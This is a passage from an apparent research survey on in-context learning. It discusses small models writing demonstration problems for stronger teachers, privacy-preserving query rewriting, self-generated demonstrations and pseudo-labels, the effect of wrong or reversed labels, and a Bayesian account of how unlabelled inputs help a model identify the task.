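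But these easily written sentences were not very useful. With the student's new sentences as demonstrations, the share of correct translations rose only from 38.4% to 40.8%. It rose to 64.8% when the student instead replaced words in the sentence to be translated. For example, the student changed "Tom bought three dozen eggs" to "Jane bought five dozen apples". The teacher's translation of the altered sentence shows how to say most of the original in Basque, and the student has to change only a few words. A new sentence about going to the store yesterday is just as valid but helps the student much less with translating the original. New sentences beat real examples in six of seven target languages, usually by two points or less. In Hebrew, they did slightly worse than no examples.

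In intent recognition, asking for help can require the ability that the student lacks. Describing an utterance as a request for the weather already labels it, and Hartmann and colleagues found that on tasks like this, the student could give an explicit description only if it could also label the input. The student can write a similar utterance without labeling the original, which is probably why new problems scored 92.3 and descriptions 82.7. It matters little if the new utterance belongs to another class, because the teacher labels it afterwards and the change can't produce a wrong label. In one successful query, a request to show a TV program became a request to play a song, which was still a good input.

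A more recent experiment measured writing and solving separately. Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI Factory*, built a system that trains small models for phones, partly on examples that a larger model writes. One of their ten tasks, nested parsing, turns a command into a nested structure of intents and details. The larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 0.02 out of 1 on this task with five real examples in its prompt, but 90% of the training examples it wrote passed the task's automatic check. By default, the system lets a model write examples for a task only if it scores at least 0.80 at solving it. Li and colleagues concluded that this rule is too strict and that testing the model as a writer would be better.

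The 0.02 and 90% figures can't be compared directly because they use different standards. To solve a problem, the model had to reproduce the dataset's answer exactly. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, did this only 24% of the time, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the dataset's own conventions. An automatic check can confirm that an example is well formed without confirming that it follows those conventions. The writer also chose both the command and the answer, so it could keep to simple cases.

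The better evidence is that the written examples were useful, accounting for 60% of the improvement on nested parsing after the first round of training. That share somewhat overstates their value, because the system tried more than 100 changes to the data and training settings for this task and discarded the 88% that made the model worse. Some of the changes it kept may have looked good by luck. Even so, this result, like the GSM8K one, suggests that solving ability is a poor guide to whether a model can write useful examples.

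### When a student and a teacher suit each other

Hartmann and colleagues listed five conditions for their method to work on a task:

1. The student does badly with no examples.
2. The student improves when it gets good examples.
3. The student can write a useful query, for example by writing similar problems.
4. The teacher does much better with no examples than the student does with eight real ones.
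5. The teacher can respond usefully to the query, for example with good labels.

Nano-2 on GSM8K meets all five conditions. Its score rises from 9.9% to 30.6% with real examples, and the teacher scores 87.8%. Pro meets the first and fourth only weakly, since it already solves 75% of the problems alone and 80% with real examples. Translation into German fails the first because Nano-2 starts at 95.4% of the teacher's score, which leaves little to gain.

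The third condition matters most for the claim about writing. Hartmann and colleagues checked the conditions before trying their method on a new dataset, so they were unlikely to include tasks where the student could not write useful problems. Their results show what happens when a weak solver can write useful problems, but not how common such tasks are.

### Sending the real question in disguise

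Most of the private-query systems from 2025 and 2026 send a version of the user's question and use the answer, instead of asking for practice problems. *Privacy-R1* (2025) splits a query into pieces and learns which to send to a remote model and which to keep local. Others rewrite the question. PAPILLON, for example, has a local model remove the private details and then combine the remote model's answer with the original question.

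Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to remove from a request only the details the task doesn't need. For example, it should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for a Python script. To get training data with reliable labels, they first chose which details would be necessary and which would not, then had a model write a request containing both. A second model read each request and sorted the details, and they discarded the request if its division didn't match the original.

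The test used medical exam questions with unnecessary personal details added. A local model with 7 billion parameters answered 47.3% correctly by itself and 62.0% when it sent rewritten queries to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 79.5% when given the full questions. PAPILLON, using the same local model, reached 59.0%, but 55.0% of its queries contained at least one unnecessary detail, compared with 4.2% for the new system.

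Counting details again makes the rewritten queries look more private than they are. Huang and colleagues used another model to look for less obvious leaks, and it flagged at least one kind in 68.4% of the queries. It flagged 39.6% for containing several harmless-looking clues that together could help identify the person. The mapping leak exposed the same weakness in replacement, which removed the names but left the pattern.

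*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to change the pattern of the request as well. Suppose a health authority asks how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The request suggests an emergency even without the hospitals' names. The paper's system, PriCon, has the local model restate the request as a mathematical problem and then invent a different story for it, such as dividing computer chips among jobs. The remote model explains how to solve the new problem, and the local model translates the method back to the original one. If the type of calculation is private, PriCon changes that too, for instance by turning the allocation problem into a search for the cheapest route through a network.

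Wang and colleagues asked the remote model to guess the original setting and purpose of 100 tasks. When they only removed private values, its first guess at both was right 93% to 96% of the time. With PriCon's full disguise, it was never right, and the local models still completed every task. But the remote model had to guess from the conversation alone. An operator who had the original request, as in the mapping leak, could identify the setting and purpose much more easily, so the two privacy results aren't comparable.

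Writing the disguise is also much harder for the local model than writing a practice problem. The model has to write a problem whose solution it can convert back into a solution to the original, which resembles the shortcut that failed for Nano-2 and Pro on GSM8K. PriCon does this by recording what each part of the new story stands for, reviewing and revising each query, and consulting the remote model an average of 5.6 to 7.2 times per task. The local models in the tests were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash, which people normally use through a server, so the experiment doesn't show that a typical phone model could do the same.

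### Phones now need less help with these tasks

Nano-2's scores are out of date. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for phones that solves 77.6% of GSM8K problems with eight examples, and a compressed version with 2.75 GB of weights still solves 73.2%. Nano-2 solved 30.6% with eight real examples and 49.1% with the best help from its teacher. Some of this progress probably comes from training on similar problems, as the phone model scored 55.7% before a final stage of training that included worked mathematics. But if a phone can solve three quarters of the problems privately, its user has less reason to send them elsewhere.

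Intent recognition has changed in the same way. On a test with 151 classes instead of seven, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by Li and colleagues scored 0.77 out of 1 before training and 0.937 after, about level with Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.933. The training took thousands of labelled examples, which an app's developer can collect in advance even if the user has none.

The Nano models are also improving. The next version, Gemini Nano 4, is based on Google's Gemma 4 models, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). The smallest of these, E2B, roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the parameters (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The size limit is becoming less strict, too. In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) ran a 177-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 18 Pro at about 14 tokens per second by keeping most of the model in storage and loading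 the parts needed for each token.

Wang and colleagues expect private consultation to move to harder reasoning and planning as local models improve. A phone's model could still use help with competition mathematics. On AIME 2026, a contest for strong high-school students, Gemma 4 E4B, the larger of the two Gemma 4 models meant for phones, scores 42.5%, and the largest in the family scores 89.2%, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The gap is large enough for a teacher to be useful, but the student would also have to write usable problems at this level. Changing the numbers in a problem about a swimming pool nearly always leaves it solvable, but the solution to a competition problem often depends on a special relationship between the numbers, and a student that doesn't see the relationship can easily destroy it.

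## One model writes and labels its own demonstrations

Most people who use a language model have no labelled examples for the prompt and no stronger model to supply the labels. They can still have the model write examples and predict the labels, then use the results as demonstrations. These demonstrations add no outside knowledge, because everything in them comes from the model's weights, the task description and the question to be answered. If the demonstrations help, they must do so by getting the model to use what it already has, for instance by showing it what an answer looks like.

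As with written training data, the model can write either the label or the input first. It only has to solve what it has written if it writes the input first.

### Writing to fit a label

In *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) used the label-first order in a method they called SG-ICL. To classify a film review as positive or negative, they first showed the model the review and asked it to write another review of a given class. One prompt reads "Generate a review: a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie" and ends by requesting a "negative" review. For every review it had to classify, the model wrote eight examples covering each class and used them as demonstrations. For tasks that ask how two sentences are related, it kept the first sentence and wrote a new second one to fit the label.

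The model was GPT-J, which He, Nassar and colleagues had also used to extend a short list of demonstrations. On all four classification tasks, GPT-J scored higher with its own demonstrations than with none. On the two film-review tasks, it scored higher with eight written examples than with as many as five real ones, so Kim and colleagues valued a written example at about 0.6 of a real one. That ratio comes from one model, two similar tasks and a single number of written examples, so it doesn't imply that 80 written examples would match 50 real ones.

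SG-ICL needs a fixed list of classes. In a multiple-choice test, the answer "B" means something different in every question, so asking for a question with the answer "B" gives the model almost no information about what to write.

### Writing the question first

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-ICL*, removed that restriction by using the other order. Their method, Self-ICL, has three steps, all performed by the same model:

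1. The model reads the task description and the test question, and writes three new questions of the same kind.
2. It answers each new question separately, with no demonstrations. These answers are pseudo-labels.
3. It answers the test question with the three questions and their pseudo-labels in the prompt.

They tested Self-ICL on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average person. They used the 23 multiple-choice tasks, which have 5,511 questions, and the same text-davinci-003 model as Synthetic Prompting. When the model answered directly, without reasoning, Self-ICL raised accuracy from 50.8% to 53.9%, or 172 more correct answers. When the model reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.5%, the same as with three real demonstrations.

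This last comparison makes the method look better than it should. Chen and colleagues list the run with real demonstrations under direct prompting in their table of costs, so those demonstrations apparently showed answers without any reasoning. It is fairer to compare the two runs with direct answers, which scored 53.9% with the model's own demonstrations and 55.5% with real ones. By that measure, the model's own demonstrations gave two thirds of the improvement that real ones did.

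The average also hides large differences between tasks. The table shows some of the direct-prompting results.

| Task (accuracy, %) | No demonstrations | Three self-written | Three real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | 49.2 | 68.0 | 52.8 |
| Ruin Names | 54.4 | 66.4 | 84.0 |
| Movie Recommendation | 63.6 | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| Logical Deduction, seven objects | 43.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Temporal Sequences | 57.6 | 35.6 | 39.2 |
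| All 23 tasks | 50.8 | 53.9 | 55.5 |

Self-ICL did better than no demonstrations on 18 tasks and worse on five. The largest loss was 22 points on Temporal Sequences, where the model has to work out from someone's schedule when they were free. Real demonstrations also lowered that score, by 18 points, so the main cause must be seeing worked examples at all, rather than flaws in the ones the model wrote. On Ruin Names, which asks for the funniest one-letter change to a name, the model's own examples gave less than half the benefit of real ones. A model that can't tell which change is funniest will probably have trouble writing good examples of the task.

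The gains were smaller on two other models. PaLM 2's text-bison-001 went from 37.8% to 38.8%, improving on 11 tasks and getting worse on ten. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct went from 48.5% to 49.7%, improving on 13 tasks and getting worse on ten. It gained 12 points on Temporal Sequences, the task where text-davinci-003 lost the most. Some of GPT-3.5's largest changes probably reflect formatting more than reasoning. On Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task, it scored 15.2% without demonstrations and 38.4% with them. Guessing would give about 50%, so it must often have failed to answer in the expected form. On Causal Judgement, also a yes-or-no task, its score fell from 42.3% to 12.3%. Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was worse at following format instructions and more often wrote invalid questions.

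Self-ICL needs five calls to the model for each question instead of one. Its direct-prompting run cost $118, compared with $15 for no demonstrations and $50 for three real ones. With five calls, a user could instead have the model answer the question five times and take the most common answer, which would be a harder baseline to beat than a single attempt.

*SELF-DEMOS* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later ran Self-ICL on GPT-3.5-turbo. On a test of choosing the right software tools, Self-ICL scored 67.0%, compared with 66.1% for step-by-step prompting alone. On GSM8K and MATH, the two methods were within a point of each other. Prompting with three real examples scored 71.9% on the tool test, even though those examples used different functions of the tool from the one the question required. The model scored highest on that test, at 75.1%, when it used the real examples as a guide to write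 new ones and kept both in the prompt.

Weak models gain little from either order. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* reran SG-ICL and Self-ICL on Llama 2 7B and found limited performance from both, mainly because the model had trouble understanding the tasks from their descriptions. A model that has trouble understanding a task can't write good examples of it either.

### The copying effect

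In Self-ICL, the model has only one real question to imitate, so its new questions can end up too close to the original. Suppose the test question is whether you return to your starting point if you take three steps, turn around and take three steps. The model writes a new question by changing the last number to four, and correctly labels it "no". If it then treats the two questions as the same, it will also answer "no" to the test question, where the correct answer is "yes".

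Lyu and colleagues named this the copying effect in 2022, meaning that a model tends to repeat the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the question. Wrong pseudo-labels make the problem worse. Even when the demonstration and the question have the same answer, copying doesn't help, because the copied label is just the model's own unaided guess at nearly the same question.

To reduce the risk, Chen and colleagues asked the model for questions that were "new", "diverse" and "creative". When they removed these words, the model's questions became more similar to the test question and accuracy fell. They also showed the model several test questions at once and used one set of written questions for the whole batch. This scored about the same as asking for diversity and cost roughly half as much, but it requires a batch of real questions.

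SG-ICL seems to contradict this, because Kim and colleagues got better results when the written reviews were closer to the test review. Including the test review in the prompt raised the average similarity from 0.07 to 0.31, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and accuracy also rose. The likely explanation is that SG-ICL writes an example for every class, while Self-ICL does not control which labels its questions receive. A positive and a negative review that both resemble the test review give the model no single label to copy, and the contrast between them may show what separates the classes.

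Chen and colleagues also tested whether the pseudo-labels mattered by replacing them with random labels. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary Self-ICL but stayed above the score with no demonstrations. Part of the benefit therefore came from the written questions and the format, and part from the guessed labels. Copying may explain some of the drop. Models may also follow the labels in a prompt even when they would otherwise have answered differently.

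This modestly supports the claim that inputs written by a model can be useful even when the model labels them badly. Text-davinci-003 answered about half of the real questions correctly without demonstrations, so many of its pseudo-labels were probably wrong. However, its own questions may have been easier than the real ones, and Chen and colleagues did not count how many of the pseudo-labels were valid.

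### How much better labels would help

*Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023) used a simpler procedure called self-contemplation prompting. Given the test question, the model writes several similar questions and their solutions in a single response. In a second call, it answers the test question with these as demonstrations. The table shows the results on the two mathematics tests when the model reasoned step by step.

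| Model and test (accuracy, %) | No demonstrations | Human-written | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 73.4 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 31.7 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 86.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 32.6 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Llama 2 34B, GSM8K | 34.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 34B, MATH | 3.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 |

The self-written demonstrations did about as well as the human-written ones throughout. They had the advantage of being tailored to each question, while the human-written ones stayed the same for the whole test. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 solved a similar number of problems with each kind, but for about 22% of the problems it succeeded with one kind and failed with the other.

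Li and colleagues checked the five demonstrations behind each of 40 GSM8K answers by hand to see whether mistakes in them mattered. All five were correct for 13 of the 20 right answers, but for only two of the 20 wrong ones. Bad demonstrations may have caused some of the wrong answers, but the difficulty of the test questions could explain much of the gap. A hard question leads the model to write hard examples, which it is more likely to get wrong, and the model is more likely to fail a hard question anyway. In three cases, the model answered correctly after getting all five of its own examples wrong. The harmless mistakes were usually in the calculation or the wording of the question, rather than in the reasoning.

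Results were less favorable outside mathematics. In *Auto-ICL*, Yang, Ma and Wei (2023) compared self-written demonstrations with plain step-by-step prompting on four groups of tasks. The demonstrations raised the arithmetic score from 63.9% to 75.3% but lowered scores on the other three groups, so the average across all four fell from 63.9% to 63.0%. When the model also wrote general instructions for solving the problem, the average rose to 68.1%.

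Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested the labels better by changing them and keeping the problems the same. They began with analogical prompting, in which the model writes related problems, solves them and answers the test question in one response, and compared it with asking for unrelated problems. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 71.5% after writing related problems, 75.1% after random mathematics problems and 75.3% after questions about biology, such as how photosynthesis works.

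One reason was that GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the related problems. Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind that GPT-3.5 had written for MATH and found that it had solved 86% of the random problems correctly but only 62% of the related ones, which were harder. They then used the problems as demonstrations in a separate prompt and tried three sources of answers for them.

| Source of the answers (accuracy on MATH, %) | Related problems | Random mathematics problems |
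|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 itself | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Random numbers | 36.0 | 37.8 |

GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with related problems than with random ones when it used its own answers, but 4.4 points better when it used GPT-4's. The problems were the same in both cases, so GPT-3.5 must have written useful problems but labeled them too poorly to benefit. This directly supports having the weaker model write and the stronger one label, as Hartmann and colleagues did. GPT-3.5's own answers were only about a point better than random numbers.

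The result does not hold on every benchmark. On GSM8K, GPT-4's answers raised the scores for both kinds of problem to about 75%, so related problems had no advantage. On five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, related examples were already the best choice with GPT-3.5's own answers, with an average score of 63.2% against 60.4% for random examples of the same type.

Writing demonstrations for a single question therefore involves a trade-off. Examples close to the question are more informative, but they are about as hard as the question, so the model labels them less reliably. The model is also more likely to copy from them.

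### Do newer models still benefit?

All of these models are old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, unlike most leading models today. A direct test would have a reasoning model write and label its own examples, then use them as demonstrations. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 each cover only part of this test.

Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, tested self-written examples on models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are newer but not reasoning models. In one condition, the model wrote a problem with its answer and then solved the test question in the same response. In the other, a prompt presented the written example as an ordinary demonstration, as Self-ICL does. The scores are low because the models mostly answered without step-by-step reasoning.

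| Model and test (accuracy, %) | No example | Same response | Ordinary demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 48.8 | 57.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH | 33.3 | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 49.9 | 54.6 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 33.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |

The ordinary demonstrations added almost nothing in three of the four rows. Gwak and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the act of creating a problem, not from the problem itself. But another of their results suggests a simpler explanation, that much of the benefit comes from producing relevant text just before the answer. When GPT-4o had to copy out a ready-made example before answering, which involves no creation, its score on MATH rose from 32.6% to 35.9%. That is more than 60% of the way to the 37.9% it reached by writing an example itself.

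Step-by-step reasoning also gives the model text to work with, and it is far more effective. With no example, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% on MATH when it reasoned step by step. Writing a problem in the same response raised this to 76.6%, and an ordinary self-written demonstration lowered it to 72.9%. Results on other tasks are mixed. *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025) found that writing examples first generally beat plain step-by-step prompting on a logic test and on questions about colored objects, but did worse on tracking objects that people swap.

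Real demonstrations have lost much of their value in mathematics too. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that worked examples mostly did not improve the reasoning of recent models such as Qwen2.5. The examples seemed to help on GSM8K largely because the grading software took the last number in a response as the answer. It therefore marked some correct answers wrong, and demonstrations reduced these errors by teaching the models to finish with the answer. Once Cheng and colleagues fixed the grading, the models did as well or better without demonstrations. Demonstrations still helped Llama 2 7B and other old or very small models, which fits the gains that SG-ICL and Self-ICL reported. If good examples no longer help a model with a task, examples it writes in imitation of them are unlikely to help either.

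Demonstrations can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, to problems that closely matched each test question. On the 2025 AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The AIME has few questions, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but every model's accuracy also fell on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

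The models showed a newer form of the copying effect, in which they repeated steps from a similar problem as well as its answer. They also carried over rules that did not fit. One test question was about a row of chairs in which nobody could have neighbors on both sides. The demonstration forbade certain adjacent pairs, and the model solved the test question as if no two people could sit next to each other.

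Wang and colleagues got better results when the model first described how the demonstration problem differed from the test question and which methods carried over, then solved the test question without seeing the demonstration. With this method and further rounds of self-correction, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on AIME than it did with no demonstrations. The extra computation probably accounts for some of the gain.

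The best evidence that demonstrations help comes from much longer prompts. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked examples. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, scored 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. Choosing examples that resembled the test question made results worse on reasoning tasks, which may be why these models improved while Wang and colleagues' models got worse. The problems were also easier than the AIME's.

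Chung and colleagues also had models write their own solutions to human-written example problems. These solutions worked better as demonstrations than those supplied with the dataset or written by a stronger model, even when some of the final answers were wrong. The researchers' explanation is that models can follow reasoning more easily when it is in their own style. This suggests that a familiar style partly makes up for errors in pseudo-labels, at least when they include the reasoning. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, scored about 76% on geometry with either 16 or 128 of the dataset's examples.

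*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model released that November, found that longer worked examples generally improved scores on MATH-500. For harder problems, its developers used no demonstrations, because long examples can limit how long the model reasons.

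## Prompts that contain problems without answers

When a model labels its own demonstrations, some of the labels will be wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, measured how much this matters by comparing prompts with correct labels to prompts where they replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. They tested 12 language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on classification tasks and multiple-choice questions. Prompts usually had 16 demonstrations.

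Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, but some losses were much larger. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. In a task with two classes, half of the random labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. GPT-J still kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. It lost more of the benefit on classification, but did better than with no demonstrations.

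This fits *Social Learning*, which found that wrong solutions in model-written arithmetic examples did little harm. If correct answers matter so little, something else in the examples must be helping.

### What demonstrations provide besides correct labels

Min and colleagues changed one feature of the demonstrations at a time:

| Change to the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|
| Random sentences from elsewhere replace the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in most cases |
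| Random English words replace the labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the label directly |
| The labels are deleted, leaving a list of inputs | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

The models benefited from seeing typical inputs, the set of possible labels and the format that pairs them. Inputs with no labels didn't help. But when Min and colleagues paired each real input with a random English word, some models kept 75% to 87% of the benefit of ordinary demonstrations. These models estimated how probable the input was given each label, rather than the reverse. So the inputs helped only when the prompt showed something after each one. A plain list of sentences looks like text that continues with another sentence rather than a label.

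### Larger models pay more attention to the labels

Later experiments found that wrong labels do more damage in some larger models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) labelled positive reviews negative and negative ones positive in the demonstrations, but kept the correct labels for the test reviews. A model that follows the reversed labels perfectly will therefore score near zero, while one that ignores them will still score well.

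Reversing all the labels reduced the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about the level of guessing. This last result helps reconcile the findings with those of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was the original GPT-3. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found, in several other model families, that reversed labels affected larger models more.

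Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, can weaken this effect. Google's PaLM fell to 31% with reversed labels, but its instruction-tuned version never did worse than guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored the ability to follow reversed labels by training models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels. The symbols had no meaning, so the models had to work out from the examples what each one stood for.

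The number of demonstrations matters too. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on classifying the sentiment of financial news with rotated labels, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". With a few demonstrations, Gemini was much less accurate with the rotated labels than with the normal ones. As the number of demonstrations rose towards 2,048, its accuracy with the rotated labels approached the level it reached with normal labels.

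A small model with a short prompt may therefore be unharmed by bad pseudo-labels because it ignores them, but a large model with hundreds of demonstrations is more likely to learn the mistakes. Leaving the labels out is one way to avoid this.

### Hundreds of unsolved problems

Agarwal and colleagues tried this in a method they called unsupervised in-context learning. The prompt has three parts:

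1. A sentence that announces problems similar to the ones that follow.
2. A list of problems without solutions, which can run to several hundred.
3. An instruction about the format of the answer, or a few solved examples that show it.

The third part provides what was missing when Min and colleagues used inputs alone. Prompts for MATH, a collection of competition problems, ended with up to four solved examples, so some of them did contain answers. Prompts for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ended with only an instruction to think step by step and finish with the letter of the answer.

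They compared these prompts with prompts that included worked solutions, written either by people or by Gemini. They kept only the Gemini solutions that reached the known correct answer, and called this method reinforced in-context learning.

On MATH, prompts with unsolved problems did at least as well as prompts with the same problems and human-written solutions. The four solved examples at the end of the prompt may explain part of this result, so it doesn't show that the human-written solutions were useless. Those four examples were written as a person thinking aloud, a style that may have suited Gemini better than the dataset's own solutions. The unsolved problems were already ahead in short prompts, where the four examples made up much of the text.

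On eight BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, the average score was 72.1% with three human-written worked examples, 77.1% with unsolved problems and 83% with Gemini's own solutions. The comparison with human-written examples is uneven because the other two methods used up to 100 problems. The gap between 77.1% and 83% is more informative and shows that good solutions still helped.

On GPQA, Gemini scored 38.8% with no examples and at least as high with unsolved questions in the prompt, but adding more of them did not reliably help. The test has only 198 questions, so small differences could easily be due to chance. In *MAPLE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tried unlabelled questions with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. On GPQA and a test of reasoning about dates, the gains were marginal and unstable compared with those from labelled examples.

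The method failed at translating English into Kurdish. Adding as many as 997 English sentences without translations did not improve Gemini's results. These sentences are very easy to write, but they contain no Kurdish. When the prompt included the translations, Gemini's score on a measure of overlap with reference translations rose from 39.5 with one example to 44.0 with 997.

All the unsolved problems in these experiments were real benchmark items, so the results do not show that problems written by a model would work as well. There seems to be no published experiment that includes a model's own problems, without answers, in a prompt, although one may exist. *Self-Evolving GPT* (2024) describes three approaches to in-context learning without human labels: labeling existing questions with a model, retrieving texts from the web to use as questions, and having a model write whole demonstrations.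 None of these leaves model-written questions unanswered. The closest evidence is probably the Self-ICL test in which model-written questions with random labels still worked better than a prompt with no demonstrations.

### How an input can identify the task

Why would an unsolved problem help at all? In an account that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, a model learns many tasks during training, and the prompt helps it work out which one it is facing. The account treats this as Bayesian inference, a standard way of updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a general version of the formula. If D is the contents of the prompt, x the question to be answered and t a possible task, the probability of an answer y is

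P(y | x, D) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) · P(t | x, D)

The model considers what the answer would be under each task and weights it by how probable that task is. Labels are one source of evidence about the task, but the inputs are evidence too. If the prompt contains only inputs x₁ to xₙ, including the question itself, then

P(t | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(t) · P(x₁ | t) · … · P(xₙ | t)

Here P(t) is the probability of the task before the model sees any inputs, and P(xᵢ | t) is the probability that the task produces the input xᵢ.

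Suppose a model sees the question "9 + 5" and has to decide which of two tasks it comes from. In ordinary addition, the answer is 14. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so the answer is 2. Before seeing any questions, the model gives ordinary addition a probability of 90% and clock addition 10%. Clock questions never contain a number above 12, but only a quarter of ordinary questions have two numbers of 12 or less. For simplicity, suppose the clock task is four times as likely as ordinary addition to produce any particular question with two numbers of 12 or less.

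The question "9 + 5" multiplies the odds in favor of clock addition by four. They rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. Now add unsolved questions such as "7 + 11" and "4 + 10" to the prompt. Each one multiplies the odds by four again:

| Unsolved questions added to the prompt | Probability of clock addition (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 88 |
| 3 | 97 |

Adding one unsolved question changes the model's most likely answer from 14 to 2, although the prompt doesn't show how to add on a clock. The model could already do clock addition, and the extra question only made that task more probable. A single solved example, such as "10 + 4 = 2", would have shown which task was meant, because ordinary addition never gives that answer.

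Inputs can't distinguish between tasks that produce the same inputs. For example, if the task is either to add two numbers or to multiply them, and both tasks use the same pairs of numbers, then seeing more pairs doesn't change the probability of either task. The prompt needs a label to show which operation to use.

Kurdish translation fails for a different reason, which is Gemini's limited knowledge of Kurdish. The prompt named the language and included one translated example, so the task was already clear, and identifying it more confidently could not make up for the missing knowledge. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* makes a similar distinction, suggesting that answers are strictly necessary only when the task is truly new to the model. It adds that inputs alone might sometimes be enough even for a new task, if the model's training leaves few plausible candidates for the task.

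The Bayesian account is only an approximation of what language models do. The order of the inputs makes no difference in the formula, but Gemini's accuracy varied when Agarwal and colleagues put the same 50 solved MATH problems in ten different orders. An order that worked well for geometry could work badly for number theory. Accuracy on MATH also fell when they used more than about 125 problems with human-written solutions, and they could not explain why. It is also unclear what Gemini could learn about a task from hundreds of unsolved problems when a few solved ones had already made it clear. Agarwal and colleagues suggested that the unsolved problems may have narrowed down the kind of mathematics needed, but the experiment doesn't test this.

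### Why written inputs add no information

The unsolved questions in the clock example were useful because whoever set them was using clock addition, and that affected which numbers appeared. Extra questions that the model writes lack this connection to the task.

Suppose that S stands for the seed examples and the model writes a new input x′ after seeing them. What it writes depends on S, its own weights and some random choices. It does not depend on the true task in any other way, so

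P(x′ | S, t) = P(x′ | S)

It follows from Bayes' rule that

P(t | S, x′) = P(t | S)

Writing an input doesn't change the probability of any task. However many we write, we learn nothing beyond what the seeds and the model already contained. This is also true of pseudo-labels if the same model guesses them.

A model can still mistake questions it wrote itself for new evidence. Suppose "9 + 5" is the only real question and the model imitates it by writing "7 + 11" and "4 + 10". If it then counts these as real questions, its confidence in clock addition rises from 31% to 88% without any new information about the task. If the task was ordinary addition, the model now favors the wrong answer. This resembles the copying effect in Self-ICL.

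Written inputs can still improve a model's answers, as several earlier experiments found. This is possible because a language model doesn't use everything it learned in training each time it answers. Working through a long multiplication on paper also adds no information, but it makes the answer easier to find. Writing examples might help a model in the same way, by bringing the right format or method into the prompt. If so, written inputs should help most when a model has the relevant ability but doesn't use it, and least when it lacks the knowledge, as with Kurdish.

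The argument assumes that the same model writes the inputs and uses them, with access to the same seeds. A different model can learn something new from them. The student in *Social Learning* had never seen the teachers' private examples, so the newly written examples gave it information about the private ones. New information can also be added after the inputs are written. When Hartmann and colleagues had a large model label the small model's problems, the labels contained knowledge that the small model lacked. A person who discards unsuitable inputs, or a program that checks them, also adds information.

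Unlike inputs written by a model, real unlabelled inputs contain information about what the task's inputs look like. Many recent methods try to use this information by having a model guess the labels.

### Pseudo-labels in very long prompts

Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, tested how many self-labelled examples a prompt can usefully hold. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 16 correctly labelled examples, then had each model label a large pool of real inputs and rate its confidence in each label. They usually kept only the tenth of labelled inputs with the highest confidence, and added examples from these to the original 16.

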